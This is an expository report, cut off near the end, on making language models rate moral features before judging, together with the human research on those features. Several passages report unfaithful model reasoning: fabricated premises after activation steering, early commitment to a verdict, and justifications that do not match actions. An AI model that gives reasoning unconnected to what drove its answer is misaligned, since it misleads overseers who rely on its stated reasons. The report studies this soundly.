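# Rating Moral Features Before Judging: Accuracy, Faithfulness and Steerability in Language Models

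## Rating moral features before giving a verdict

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will morally judge almost any case a user describes. The judgment may be a word, such as "wrong" or "acceptable", or a score for wrongness. By default, the model judges immediately or after reasoning in no set form. In a more structured procedure, the model must first rate the case on a short list of morally relevant properties, such as how much harm the act did or whether the person meant it, and then give its judgment.

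A *feature* is one of those named properties. A *rating* is the value that a model or a person gives a feature in one case, and the *verdict* is the final moral judgment. The *combining rule* turns the ratings into a verdict, and a feature's *weight* is how much it counts in that rule.

*An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Varshney, 2026) proposes a version of this procedure. Dyadic morality is a psychological theory on which people find an act wrong when they perceive an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. A language model would rate how intentional the agent was, how vulnerable the victim was and how far the act caused the harm, and fixed algebra would derive the verdict from those ratings. On this theory, two people who disagree about a case run the same computation on different ratings. If that is right, a rating step would show what they disagree about,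 such as the agent's intent.

People who favour rating moral features first hope that it will bring verdicts closer to human ones, that the verdicts will actually be based on the ratings, and that anyone who thinks a rating is wrong can change it and so change the verdict. A system can fulfil one of these hopes without fulfilling the others.

### An invented case

Suppose a carer takes money from a confused patient's purse, and a model rates the case from 0 to 10 on each of four features. The combining rule is a weighted sum of the ratings, and a sum of 5 or more means "wrong". The case, ratings and weights are made up for illustration.

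| Feature | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Intent | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Vulnerability | 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Unfairness | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Score | | | 6.7 |

The score is 6.7, which is 1.7 above the threshold, so the verdict is "wrong". Intent is the only feature that could change the verdict on its own. If the model had rated intent at 3, perhaps because the carer half believed the purse was her own, the score would be 4.9 and the verdict "not wrong". Lowering harm to 0 would give 5.5 and lowering vulnerability to 0 would give 5.1, both still above the threshold.

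Rules other than a weighted sum can produce different verdicts from the same ratings. Varshney's formula multiplies its three factors, then raises the product to a power and scales it, so a zero on any factor makes the wrongness zero. Some evidence also suggests that plain addition only roughly describes how language models judge. *Moral Composition Arena*, the benchmark in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), compares models' judgments of single acts with their judgments of people described by two acts. Adding the single-act scores explained 73% of the variance in the combined scores, but the more extreme act counted for extra. The benchmark combined separate acts rather than features of one act, so this result doesn't refute a weighted sum of ratings, though it suggests the sum may be just a convenient approximation.

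### Accuracy, faithfulness and steerability

*Accuracy* means agreement with human moral judgments or labels. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), two psychology experts judged how much responsibility and blame people in short stories deserved. The researchers kept the 7,639 questions on which both experts gave the same answer, and scored 32 models by how often they matched it. A model that disagreed with both experts would be marked wrong even if it had the better argument. The researchers call their aim descriptive and do not assume that the human answers are the rational ones.

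So accuracy in predicting human verdicts is different from moral rightness, and getting the facts right can even make the predictions less accurate. In *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) had GPT-4 estimate what would happen to a fishing community if more and more people started using a powerful new hook. Its estimates matched the experimenters' calculations exactly, but human estimates didn't, so GPT-4's precision made the resulting predictions of human verdicts worse.

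Most evaluations of moral competence nonetheless measure whether verdicts match, as Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain in *Beyond Verdicts*. A 2026 paper in *Nature*, which the University of Alabama at Birmingham summarised for a general audience, argues that current tests cannot prove moral competence, and that public trust also depends on showing how and why a model responds as it does.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the stated ratings cause the verdict rather than merely accompany it. An *intervention* tests this by changing a rating, holding the case fixed, and observing what happens to the verdict. If the carer's intent rating is changed from 9 to 3, a faithful system using the combining rule above must switch its verdict to "not wrong".

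Self-consistency is weaker than faithfulness but easy to mistake for it. A verdict is *self-consistent* when it matches what the model's own unedited ratings imply. A model that writes 4, 9, 8 and 6 and then "wrong" passes that check, but it might have written "wrong" whatever the ratings were. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference on chemistry grading, fact-checking, table reading and code tracing. Models often gave answers that fitted their own intermediate steps, then failed to update them when the researchers edited those steps. None of the four tasks was moral, but the distinction does not depend on the subject.

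*Steerability* is the ability to change verdicts predictably by changing ratings, weights or the model's internal activity. Almost any tampering will change some verdicts, so a change counts as steering only if it is predictable.

A system can have any one of the three properties alone:

- Accuracy alone: a model agrees with people on nine cases in ten because it has met thousands of similar cases in its training text. It fills in the ratings as a formality. Editing them does nothing, and nobody has found a setting that moves its verdicts in a chosen direction.
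- Faithfulness alone: a small network with random, untrained connections receives the four ratings and nothing else, and outputs a verdict. The ratings cause every verdict it gives. But its agreement with people is no better than chance, and since raising harm from 4 to 5 may turn "wrong" into "fine" and a further step to 6 may turn it back, an editor cannot tell beforehand which way a change will push.
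- Steerability alone: an engineer finds a direction in a model's internal activity that pushes the verdict towards "wrong" when strengthened and towards "fine" when weakened. It works whatever the written ratings are, and the model's verdicts match human ones poorly with or without the push.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports a real counterpart to the last case. The researchers added such a direction to the activity of small language models while the models reasoned, and often flipped their answers from right to wrong. The models then sometimes made up a premise to fit the new answer (in one sports question, that Lionel Messi is a basketball player), and sometimes stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. The researchers could control the answer, but a reader of the written reasoning would have learned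 little about what produced it.

### The two-step form

Write x for the case, c for the list of ratings and y for the verdict. The procedure then has two steps:

c = g(x), then y = f(c).

The function g turns the description of the carer into (4, 9, 8, 6), and f turns those four numbers into 6.7 and "wrong". Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave this design its current name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), along with a simple method for building it into modern neural networks. A person can then edit a predicted concept and see how the output changes. They credit earlier versions from 2009, which used named attributes to recognise faces and animals.

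What matters in f(c) is what it leaves out. The second step does not take x as an input, so two cases with identical ratings must get identical verdicts, however different the stories. Compare

y = f(x, c),

where the second step takes the ratings and the case as well. Now the ratings may matter a lot, a little or not at all, and no inspection of the ratings will tell which. Koh and colleagues call the extra route from x to y a side channel, and point out that it spoils interventions: an editor who changes one concept cannot isolate its effect, because the unedited case goes on influencing the output.

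For a language model, x is everything in the prompt, including material that no one would list as a moral feature. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) reports that models' wrongness scores for the same act changed with the role assigned in the prompt. Scores were often harsher than average under the role of debt collector and often more permissive under the role of judge, although scores for severe acts such as killing changed little. If the verdict has the form f(x, c), the assigned role can change the verdict without changing any rating.

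### Three layouts, and how the verdict can get round the ratings

There are three main ways to arrange the steps, and they differ in how much they do to close the side channel.

In layout (a), the model writes the ratings and the verdict in one text. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar layout. Its prompts have the model write a structured record in which it identifies the key moral issue, considers intentions and context, looks from several perspectives, pulls the analysis together and then gives its answer. Layout (a) needs only a prompt. Its verdict has the form f(x, c), because a language model produces each word from all the text before it. When the model writes "wrong", it still has access to both the story of the purse and the ratings, so it can judge directly from the story.

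A model that rates moral features before giving a verdict may have settled on the verdict before writing any ratings. Cox and colleagues recorded the internal activity of five small models just before they began reasoning, and used a simple linear classifier to predict the final answer from it. On questions about whether some social behaviour was acceptable, the classifier's AUC was 0.993 to 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On logical deduction it was 0.69 to 0.88. The models answered the social questions about as well without written reasoning as with it, whereas most of them needed it for deduction, so models may decide early because a question is easy, not because it is moral. These models also reasoned in free prose and did not rate features, so the study is only indirect evidence about rated verdicts.

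Sometimes the early decision is visible in the text. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "early commitment" for taking a side within the first third of the analysis, before weighing the case properly. Some of the 13 models in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gave moral justifications that did not match the action they chose.

In layout (b), the model writes only the ratings, and a separate formula computes the verdict. In one of the cases that Kwon and colleagues used, a stranger offers a man called Hank a thousand dollars to break all his neighbour's windows. GPT-4 supplied values for two features, the size of the offer and the cost of undoing the damage. A formula from moral psychology took over from there:

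p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × cost)))

Here p is the predicted acceptability of the act, β sets how heavily the cost counts against the offer, and γ sets how sharply p changes as the balance between them shifts. *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach to deciding whether a chatbot should answer a risky request. A language model lists the harms and benefits an answer could bring and labels each for likelihood, severity and immediacy. A formula with 28 readable weights then adds them up. A community with other priorities can adjust those weights without changing the language model.

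The formula never receives the story, so the case can affect the verdict only through the ratings. Somov and colleagues found that handing the final calculation to an external tool removed most of the failures to update in their non-moral tasks. But the model still reads the case while rating it, and its overall impression can affect each rating. Psychologists call this a halo effect in human raters. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found it in language models that grade essays. When a model scored separate qualities in a single call, a common impression influenced the scores, and using a separate call for each quality halved the effect. It is still unknown whether the models show a stronger halo effect than trained human graders.

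Moral cases encourage the same thing, perhaps more strongly. In the Knobe effect, which Varshney builds into his algebra, people judge an executive who cares only about profit and starts a programme that affects the environment. They say he caused the side effect intentionally if it is harmful but not if it is beneficial, though his attitude is the same in both versions. A model with the same habit might rate the carer's intent at 9 because the theft is ugly, even though the text gives little evidence of what she had in mind. The formula would still return 6.7, and editing the intent rating would still change the score exactly as it should. Intervening on the ratings cannot detect this fault because it tests only f, and the fault is in g.

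Layout (c) puts both the feature ratings and the verdict inside one network. The builder trains one layer to hold a value for each named feature, and the output depends on the case only through that layer. The network produces no intermediate text that it could ignore when giving the verdict, and it does not read the story a second time. The remaining problem is leakage, which *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) defines as information about the answer that the predicted concept values carry beyond the concepts themselves. For example, an intent value of 9.1 instead of 9.0 could come to mean "the victim is a patient", and the rest of the network could learn to use that information.

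Closing the side channel also has a drawback, because the more strictly a system bases its verdict on the ratings, the more its accuracy depends on having the right list of features. Suppose the patient had asked the carer to take the money and buy groceries. In layout (a), the model can take this into account and answer "not wrong", even if none of its four ratings covers permission. A strict f(c) cannot, unless the permission happens to lower the ratings for intent or harm. Otherwise it needs a rating for consent, which *Morality is Contextual* (2025) lists among the features that a language model identified as distinguishing groups of moral scenarios.

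## The features that drive human moral judgment

Research on how people make moral judgments is the natural source of features for a model to rate. If accuracy means agreement with people, the features worth rating are those that influence human verdicts.

The two-step procedure closely resembles appraisal theory, an account of emotion that Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus developed in the 1960s. According to the theory, an event produces an emotion only after a person evaluates it on a handful of dimensions. Each evaluation is called an *appraisal*, and the pattern of appraisals predicts what the person will feel. The dimensions usually include agency (who or what caused the event), control (whether anyone could have prevented it) and goal conduciveness (whether it helps or hinders what the person wants).

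Suppose a woman misses a job interview because her train is late. If a storm brought down the power lines, nobody had control, and she will probably feel disappointed. If the driver stopped for a cigarette, she will probably be angry. If the train is usually late and she should have caught an earlier one, she is more likely to feel regret. The outcome is equally bad for her goals in each case, and only agency and control differ.

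In *Moral judgment as information processing*, Guglielmo (2015) reviews a model by the psychologist Bernard Weiner that applies this idea to morality. Observers ask whether a person could control the cause of a bad outcome. If so, they hold the person responsible, get angry and may retaliate. If the person could not control the cause, as with a heart attack, they feel sympathy and may help. Guglielmo objects that control is too coarse a feature. A murderer and a careless driver who kills a pedestrian could both have acted otherwise, yet people judge them very differently, so observers must also consider what each had in mind.

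### Separating intent, outcome and cause

People who want to hurt someone usually expect to succeed, and often do, so everyday cases rarely reveal whether desire, belief or outcome matters to moral judgment. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) varied the three independently in short stories. In one, Jenny and a partner are welding metal in a sculpture class. Jenny either wants to burn her partner's hand or doesn't, she either believes that the heat will travel down the metal and burn it or doesn't, and the partner either gets burned or happens to let go in time. Cushman wrote eight stories of this kind, each with eight versions, and each participant read one version of each story. One group of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was on a seven-point scale, and other groups of 160 rated blame, permissibility or punishment.

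In another experiment, someone always got hurt, but the stories differed in who or what caused the injury. In one story, either Jenny's welding burned her partner, or the partner let go of Jenny's piece, picked up a different piece of hot metal and was burned by that. The table shows how much of the variation between versions of a story each fact explained. Interactions and error account for the rest.

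| What varied, and the question | Belief | Desire | Outcome or cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or no harm: wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Harm or no harm: permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Harm or no harm: blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Harm or no harm: punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |
| Who caused the harm: wrongness | 64% | 18% | 6% |
| Who caused the harm: blame | 25% | 3% | 56% |
| Who caused the harm: punishment | 36% | 10% | 36% |

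In every row, Jenny's beliefs mattered more than her desires. Cushman finds this intuitive. Serving a guest a cake you believe is poisonous is wrong even if you wish the guest no harm. It seems much less wrong if you only hope the cake is poisonous and don't believe at all that it is.

In Cushman's study, the outcome hardly affected judgments of wrongness and permissibility but accounted for a fifth or more of the variation in judgments of blame and punishment. Cushman proposes that people use two processes. They judge wrongness by starting from the act and examining the agent's state of mind. When they judge blame and punishment, they also start from the harm and look for whoever caused it. If this is right, a model of wrongness judgments needs different weights from a model of blame judgments, even if both use the same ratings.

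A designer cannot copy these percentages as weights, because they depend on how much the versions differed. If Cushman had compared a dead partner with an unhurt one, the outcome would probably have explained more.

A later test found a much smaller difference between the questions, with the outcome considerably affecting judgments of wrongness too. Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues (2024), in *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics*, had 145 French psychology students judge 60 stories, answering about wrongness in some blocks and about blame in others. On a scale from 0 to 6, intent raised the ratings by 2.46 points, the presence of harm by 0.78 and causing the harm by 0.90. Causing the harm raised blame (0.98) more than wrongness (0.82). The effects of intent and of the presence of harm also differed between the two questions in the direction Cushman would predict, but these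 differences were not statistically significant.

The difference in design may explain some of the conflict. Cushman asked each person one kind of question, while Gaboriaud and colleagues asked everyone both kinds and concede that their participants may have stopped distinguishing between them. But a between-person design doesn't reliably reveal the contrast either. Gaboriaud and colleagues cite work by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery in which the outcome affected every type of judgment when different people saw the lucky and unlucky versions, mostly because people thought the unlucky agent had been more negligent. When the same people saw both versions, only judgments about punishment still depended on luck.

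Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, gives another reason to keep the questions separate, which is that many events, such as breaking one's own leg, are bad without being morally wrong. In a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong" in American English, only one arguably concerned an unintentional act. Malle adds that judgments of wrongness depend on the agent's reasons. A father who knowingly and intentionally hurts his daughter while pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot has done nothing wrong. Ratings of harm, intent and vulnerability would all be high, so anyone judging from a list of features that omits justification would conclude that he acted wrongly.

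### Weights that shift, and intent that splits

The weight of intent also depends on who is judging and in what circumstances. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people make moral judgments while doing a second task that taxes their attention. These people can still tell an accident from a deliberate act, but they condemn accidents more harshly than undistracted people do. In this report's terms, their rating of intent is intact, but they give it less weight.

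Group loyalty seems to affect both how people rate moral features and how much weight they give them. According to Kupfer and colleagues, strong political partisans in the United States gave less weight to innocent explanations when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. In another study, people given identical information rated the actions of a political or racial outgroup member as more intentional. Culture also matters. People in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to mental states than people in eight small-scale societies, although judgments within every society varied with the kind of case.

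Intent may not be a single feature. Plaks, Fortune and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Culture and Gender on Judgments of Intent and Responsibility*, distinguish having the goal in mind from controlling the act. In their story, Barbara plans to poison her husband John. In one version, she is thinking about killing him when he dies of an allergy to another dish. In another, she pours the poison on purpose while thinking about something else. Averaged over students in Canada and China, both versions scored 3.98 out of 5 on an index of responsibility and blame, compared with 4.38 when Barbara had both kinds of intent and 2.94 when she had neither. But North Americans judged Barbara more harshly than Chinese and South Asian participants did when she had the goal in mind, and the gap closed or slightly reversed when she instead controlled the act. A single rating for intent would not capture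 this cultural difference.

### Why a plain sum can mislead

In Cushman's first two experiments, belief, desire and outcome had mostly additive effects on moral judgment. This surprised him, because the standard theory of blame treated causing harm as a precondition, so intent should have counted for little without it. He found an interaction only when he varied who caused the harm. Belief then mattered more if the agent was the cause, and this interaction explained 5% of the variation in blame and in punishment.

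Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments*, replicated the interaction for punishment with 80 students and 60 stories. In one story Cindy orders a cocktail for a friend who has to drive and has asked for something without alcohol. Cindy thinks the drink is alcoholic or thinks it isn't. Her friend gets home safely, crashes because of the drink, or crashes because she hits an animal. Participants gave the agent between 0 and 6 penalty tokens, with these averages across all the stories:

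| | No harm | Harm from another cause | Harm caused by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | 1.47 | 1.97 | 2.77 |
| Intentional | 3.19 | 3.50 | 4.56 |

Start with the unintentional case in which something else caused the harm, at 1.97 tokens. Intent adds 1.53 to that, and causing the harm adds 0.80. A plain sum therefore predicts

1.97 + 1.53 + 0.80 = 4.30

for someone who means harm and causes it. Participants gave 4.56. The missing 0.26 is the interaction, since intent was worth 1.79 tokens when the agent caused the harm and only 1.53 when something else did. If a severe penalty began at 4.5 tokens, the sum would get this case wrong.

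Still, 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 6 is small, and intent gained weight only when the agent caused the harm. With no harm, intent made a difference of 1.72 points. Gaboriaud and colleagues (2024) found a weak interaction in the opposite direction, with the presence of harm mattering slightly less when the act was intentional.

Multiplying the features would be a worse mistake. Varshney's formula gives zero wrongness if any factor is zero, so an attempt that harmed nobody would not count as wrong at all. People gave such attempts 3.19 tokens of punishment, more than the 2.77 they gave for accidental harm. A defender of the formula could reply that punishment differs from wrongness, or that the person judging an attempt still imagines a harm. Under the second reply, the harm rating would measure what might have happened instead of what did, and a system would need to make that explicit.

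Averages can also hide differences in the rules people use. Cushman's last experiment concerned a runner who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival is fatally allergic to them. The rival is unharmed in one version and dies in the other, because the salad happened to contain hazelnuts, which he was allergic to. The death makes the poisoner no less guilty, yet 34.5% of participants gave him no prison time when the rival died, against 19.5% when he lived. In a second sample, the figures were 45% and 16%. Among those who did punish, the sentences were about the same in both versions. Cushman's explanation, which he calls *blame blocking*, is that some people look for the cause of the death, find the hazelnuts, and never consider the poisoner's intentions. This is closer to ignoring intent than to giving it less weight, though the evidence comes from a single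 pair of stories.

When several people contribute to a harm, one person's intent can affect how much another is blamed. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (Cheung, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) asked participants about a man who tells another man to attack a woman, who then dies. Participants blamed the attacker somewhat more than the instigator, by 54 to 46 as shares of 100. When the instigator had wanted her dead and not just hurt, the gap was no longer significant, and across the studies an instigator's intent to kill reduced the blame for the attacker. To represent this, a feature list needs a separate intent rating for each person and a rule that lets one person's rating affect the verdict on another.

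### Harm and vulnerability

The social psychologist Kurt Gray ties these features together in his theory of dyadic morality, the basis of Varshney's algebra. He proposes that people compare every suspected wrong to a template of an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim, and that the more closely an act matches the template, the more immoral it seems. Harm here means perceived harm, and it comes in degrees. Hitting a child matches the template better than hitting a boxer, which matches it better than hitting a punchbag.

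Vulnerability therefore belongs on the list beside intent and harm. The law gives it weight too, but a weighted sum would not capture its effect, because a vulnerable victim can make intent count for less. Kupfer and colleagues point out that legislators often drop the requirement to prove a guilty mind when the victim is vulnerable or the activity dangerous. In the United States, for example, selling alcohol to a minor is often an offence whatever the seller believed about the buyer's age.

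People also disagree about who is vulnerable. Gray, Jake Womick and colleagues call these beliefs *assumptions of vulnerability* and have measured them by asking Americans how easily various targets can be harmed or mistreated. The targets fall into four groups: the environment, marginalised people, the powerful (such as police officers and business leaders) and the divine (such as God and the Bible). Liberals rate marginalised people as very vulnerable and the powerful as hardly vulnerable at all. Conservatives see a smaller difference between those two groups, and they rate the divine as more vulnerable than liberals do. On this account, two people can combine moral features by the same rule, with the same weights, and still reach opposite verdicts on a protest that blocks a police station or a play that mocks scripture.

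### Fairness, and whether every wrong is a harm

*Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* lists the five foundations of moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Fairness covers justice, equality and discrimination. It is separate from harm because people can object to how someone distributes a benefit even if nobody ends up worse off. Kupfer and colleagues give a case where fairness overrides another concern. People generally approve of leniency towards family and friends, but they find it unacceptable for a professor to favour a relative when choosing between students.

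Liberals endorse the harm and fairness foundations more strongly than conservatives do, and the other three less strongly. *Spanning our differences*, an article on disagreement among physicians, summarises Haidt's view that moral disputes are often about how much weight each foundation deserves. Some psychologists doubt that the foundations are basic. *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition* contrasts the theory with an older account, in which people are drawn to conservatism partly because it reduces fear and uncertainty and justifies inequality.

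Gray's and Haidt's theories imply different ways to change a verdict. In one story from Haidt's research, someone cuts up the national flag and cleans the bathroom with it. If Haidt is right, people who condemn this give loyalty a heavy weight, and a system could imitate them by raising that weight. If Gray is right, they see a victim, perhaps the nation or those who died for it, and the system would need to change a rating instead.

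The main evidence that some wrongs are not harms comes from stories like that one. Guglielmo describes a study in which people read stories, including the flag story, about disgusting or disrespectful acts that hurt nobody. How bad the stories made them feel predicted their moral judgments better than how much harm they saw. In another study, on unusual but harmless sexual acts, 49% of conservatives and 33% of liberals condemned something without being able to give a reason. Gray responds that an act the experimenter considers harmless can still seem harmful to the person judging it. He also argues that when people see a wrong with no obvious victim, they tend to imagine one.

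A second argument for separate kinds of wrong concerned intent. Young and Saxe (2011) argued that intent may not matter for all moral judgments, and early studies found that it mattered less when an act was disgusting than when it was harmful. That would suggest that moral features combine differently in judgments about sanctity. Kupfer and colleagues report that the difference disappears when researchers match the information about intent across the two kinds of story, and that it is absent even in Iran, where purity is morally very important. These findings make the argument much weaker, but they do not prove that disgusting acts are harms, even if intent matters equally for both.

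Gray's position also has a problem. If people supply a victim because they have already decided that an act is wrong, their harm rating may predict their verdict well only because it restates that verdict. For a designer, the narrower practical question is whether adding a fairness rating improves predictions that already use a harm rating. If the fairness rating mostly repeats the harm rating, a weighted sum may count the same concern twice.

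### Judging first and rating afterwards

This problem extends beyond harm, since people may reach a verdict first and then choose ratings of intent, cause and negligence that fit it. Malle cites experiments in which the brain responds differently to good and bad moral stimuli within 300 to 600 milliseconds, too fast for much deliberation. In Haidt's social intuitionist model, such reactions usually produce moral judgments, and people add reasoning later if asked for it.

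Mark Alicke's *culpable control model* explains how an early reaction could distort the ratings. Something about the person or the outcome triggers a spontaneous negative evaluation, which increases blame directly. The evaluation also leads people to exaggerate how much the person caused, intended or foresaw the outcome, because this justifies the blame they already want to assign. In Alicke's best-known study, a man speeding home has an accident. People judged him more of a cause of the accident if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present, though he drove the same way in both versions.

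People call an executive's side effect on the environment intentional if it is harmful but not if it is beneficial. This pattern, the Knobe effect, looks like another case of people distorting their judgments to justify blame, but Joshua Knobe, who discovered it, disagrees. He thinks the ordinary concept of intentional action has a moral judgment built into it, as do the concepts of causing, deciding and knowing. If he is right, even an honest person couldn't rate intent independently of the moral verdict.

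Guglielmo argues that Alicke's model is hard to refute as it stands, because it allows every path between evaluation, ratings and blame. He also finds weak evidence for its distinctive claim, that evaluation affects blame directly. In four studies, a man shot an intruder who turned out to be either a dangerous criminal or his daughter's boyfriend. The outcome affected blame through perceived negligence in all four (average correlation 0.42), but directly in only one (average 0.17). The effect through negligence may reflect sensible inference. A man who shoots his daughter's boyfriend perhaps should have known who might be in the house, and a driver with cocaine to hide may well be more reckless in general.

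The Knobe effect may have a similar explanation. People expect others to avoid doing harm, so an executive who is indifferent to harming the environment reveals something about his attitude, whereas one who is indifferent to helping it reveals little. When researchers made the harming executive more reluctant and the helping executive more welcoming, people judged the two side effects equally intentional. When participants could choose descriptions other than "intentional", they mostly said that the executive had brought about the effect knowingly, equally often for harm and for help. Knobe also ran a version in which the side effect either violated or complied with a Nazi law. In that version, 81% of participants called the violation intentional, although it was the good outcome, and only 30% called compliance intentional. This suggests that breaking a norm drives the effect more than doing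 wrong does.

There is also evidence for the usual order, in which ratings come before verdicts. People judge killing to be worse than letting die, and harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect. Cushman and Young (2011) found that both distinctions also affect non-moral judgments. The first affects moral judgment mainly through beliefs about causation and the second mainly through beliefs about intention, as one would expect if people rate first. On balance, the evidence favours the view that ratings influence verdicts. Verdicts also have some influence on ratings, but the size and cause of that effect are disputed.

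Much of the research cannot settle whether people rate these features before or after they reach a verdict, however. When Cushman tells participants that Jenny did not expect to burn anyone, they don't have to infer what she expected. His experiments therefore show that facts about the agent's mind change verdicts, but not that a person's rating of an unclear mind does. As Guglielmo observes, people usually have to work out mental states for themselves. Correlations help even less. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, collected verdicts and ratings from about 1,200 people on variants of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a threat from five people to one. With the other ratings held constant, blame and responsibility were significantly related to how right the act seemed, but intention and causation were not. Blame is itself a moral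 judgment, and the researchers decline to say which of the ratings came first.

People's explanations of their moral judgments are no more reliable as a guide to what drives those judgments. Guglielmo reports a study that asked participants to justify judgments they had made in line with a known principle. When the principle was that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, 68% could not give an adequate justification, even though the distinction had shaped their verdicts.

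The wording of the intent question therefore matters for a system that treats ratings as inputs. Asking "Did she know that the money was not hers, and what in the text shows it?" leaves less room for the Knobe effect than asking "How intentional was this?" A designer could also ask for the intent rating before revealing the outcome, but that discards real evidence when the outcome indicates how careful the agent was. A cleaner check is to state the agent's beliefs and wishes outright, change only the outcome, and see whether the intent rating changes. If it does, the outcome is affecting the rating even though the agent's beliefs and wishes are already known.

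Human ratings aren't a neutral standard for checking a model's ratings of moral features. If people call a harmful side effect intentional partly because it is harmful, a model that reproduces their intent ratings exactly will also reproduce this effect of harm. The model would score well on accuracy for intent, but correcting its rating to fit the agent's actual state of mind would move its verdict away from the human one.

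## How well language models rate moral features

A model can misrate a moral feature before any rule combines the ratings. In the two-step form, this is an error in g, which turns the story into numbers, and researchers can test for it without asking for a verdict. They usually compare the model's ratings with those of several people. This standard isn't neutral, but it shows whether the model picks out roughly what human readers do.

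### What goes into the prompt

Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) published their rating prompts in full in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. Their main experiment studied how people change their minds, but for a side analysis they needed to know how serious each of 135 dilemmas was and whom it affected. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask readers whether they behaved badly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rated the severity of each dilemma from 1 to 7, using a prompt that describes only the odd numbers. A 1 is a matter of taste or etiquette that people forget within days, a 3 is a spoiled occasion or a small sum of money, a 5 is lasting damage, for example to a close relationship, and a 7 is life-altering, such as financial ruin or a threat to a child's welfare.

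The researchers also instructed the model to "Rate the stakes, not the blame", which meant keeping its view of who is at fault out of the severity rating and not guessing at facts the post leaves out. In a different prompt, they asked which groups of people the situation affects, and whether any of them is a child or is vulnerable through age, illness or disability. The model answered each prompt three times, and the researchers averaged the severity ratings and took the majority label for everything else. Handing a sister's child over to protective services scored 7 for severity, while giving a globe to a friend who believes the earth is flat scored 1.

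Raters also need a way to report that a text doesn't mention a feature. For *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (Zhan, Ong and Li, 2023), two trained annotators rated Reddit posts about COVID-19 on 24 appraisal dimensions, from 1 to 9 or "not mentioned". They chose "not mentioned" for fairness about 80% of the time, so the researchers dropped fairness from their analysis. Fairness would probably come up more often in moral cases than in these posts, which were about emotions. But a model without this option has to give a number even when the text provides no basis for one. If the model does have the option and uses it, the combining rule has to handle a missing rating. In the example of the carer and the purse, if unfairness were not mentioned, counting it as 0 would lower the score from 6.7 to 5.5. Leaving it out and scaling up the other three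 weights to sum to 1 would give 6.9.

### Agreement with human raters

To check the model, Chen and colleagues had three people label who was affected in 50 of the posts, and three people choose the more serious post in each of 68 pairs. In the table, precision is the share of the model's positive labels that the human majority agreed with, and recall is the share of the majority's positive labels that the model also gave. F1 combines the two, and 1 is a perfect score.

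| Feature | Model's precision | Model's recall | Model's F1 | Average annotator's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which groups are affected | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Which of two posts is more serious | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| A child is affected | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Anyone vulnerable is affected | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The last column slightly overstates how well the annotators did, because each annotator's own label counted towards the majority. The model was still about as good as a person at saying whom a dilemma affects and which of two is worse. It did less well on vulnerability. It flagged every vulnerable person the majority did, but the majority rejected 44% of its flags. In one post from the full set, for example, someone refused to let a parent with waiting children jump a queue, and the model marked a child as affected. Part of the disagreement is about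 who counts as vulnerable, since one of the three annotators flagged vulnerable people almost as freely as the model did, with a precision of 0.63.

A one-sided error like this does not average out over many cases. A vulnerability rating of 8 adds 1.6 points to the carer's score, so a model that consistently overrates victims' vulnerability will keep raising scores above the threshold of 5.

The severity check is also incomplete because comparing pairs only tests whether the model puts posts in the right order. A model that rated every post a point too high would still pass. That error wouldn't affect a correlation, which is how Chen and colleagues used the ratings, but it would cause mistakes in a rule with a fixed threshold.

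Human raters disagree with each other, which limits how closely a model can be expected to match them. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, the two annotators still differed by an average of 1.7 points on the nine-point scale after training, and their ratings correlated at only about 0.5. A model whose rating is a point or two away from one person's may be no further off than a second person would be.

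### Finding the features in an untidy story

The prompts above name each feature, so the model only has to give its value. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find the features themselves. Six models and a group of ordinary people read moral stories. They named the features that mattered, divided 100 points of weight among them, explained why each one mattered, drew a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 other people then compared the responses in pairs and picked the better one on each of these five tasks.

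The researchers turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a reader prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

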